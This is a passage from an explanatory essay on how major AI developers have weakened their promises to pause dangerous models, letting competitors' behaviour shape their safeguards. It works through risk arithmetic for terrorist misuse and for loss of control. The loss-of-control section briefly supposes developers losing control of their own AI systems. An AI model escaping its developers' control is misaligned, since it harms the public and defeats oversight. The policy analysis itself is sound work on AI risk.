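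A developer that escapes pressure can also make others less careful. FLI's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. They criticized Anthropic most. One reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Two of the high-rated developers now allow for what competitors do.

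- **Anthropic** replaced its promise to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. It may also justify continuing by comparing its models' abilities and safeguards with theirs. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, its board and the independent trust that helps to oversee the company must approve.
- **OpenAI** may adjust its safeguards to take account of risks that other developers have already created. It has to acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the others'.

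The reasoning has some force, because relaxing safeguards adds less risk when another developer has already released an equally capable model with weak ones. Suppose a careless developer's model gives terrorists a 2% chance each year of carrying out a major attack. A second developer with an equally capable model might add only 0.1 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards, because the terrorists already have a tool that works. If the first developer had been careful, the same decision would have added the full 2 points.

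OpenAI's last condition limits the damage, but perhaps not by much. If its safeguards rate 9 out of 10 and a rival's rate 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. If the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The requirement not to increase overall risk is stricter, but it depends on OpenAI's own estimate, made when it wants to release a model.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, but each developer that might lose control of its own system adds a separate danger. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is about 4.9%, and a sixth with the same risk raises it to about 5.9%. A developer could reasonably let competitors' behaviour affect its filters against misuse but not its decisions about when to pause training.

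Low-rated developers may not be the competitors these companies have in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest rivals, and either could cite the other. A far weaker model also gives them little excuse, because a terrorist would gain more from their own models. Low-rated developers should have more influence as they catch up, as several Chinese companies were doing in 2026.

Calls for an industry-wide pause have the same weakness, because a single developer that felt no pressure to join could keep all the others from pausing. FLI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or stopping, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms everyone can verify.

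Meta's delay of Muse shows that a company will sometimes pause without waiting for its rivals. Infobae quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta did not ask everyone else to do it first. But the delay protected people Meta hoped to win as users, so Meta could expect to benefit. A pause that mainly protected other people would give rivals time to win the users Meta wanted, and Meta has weakened its promise to pause in such cases.
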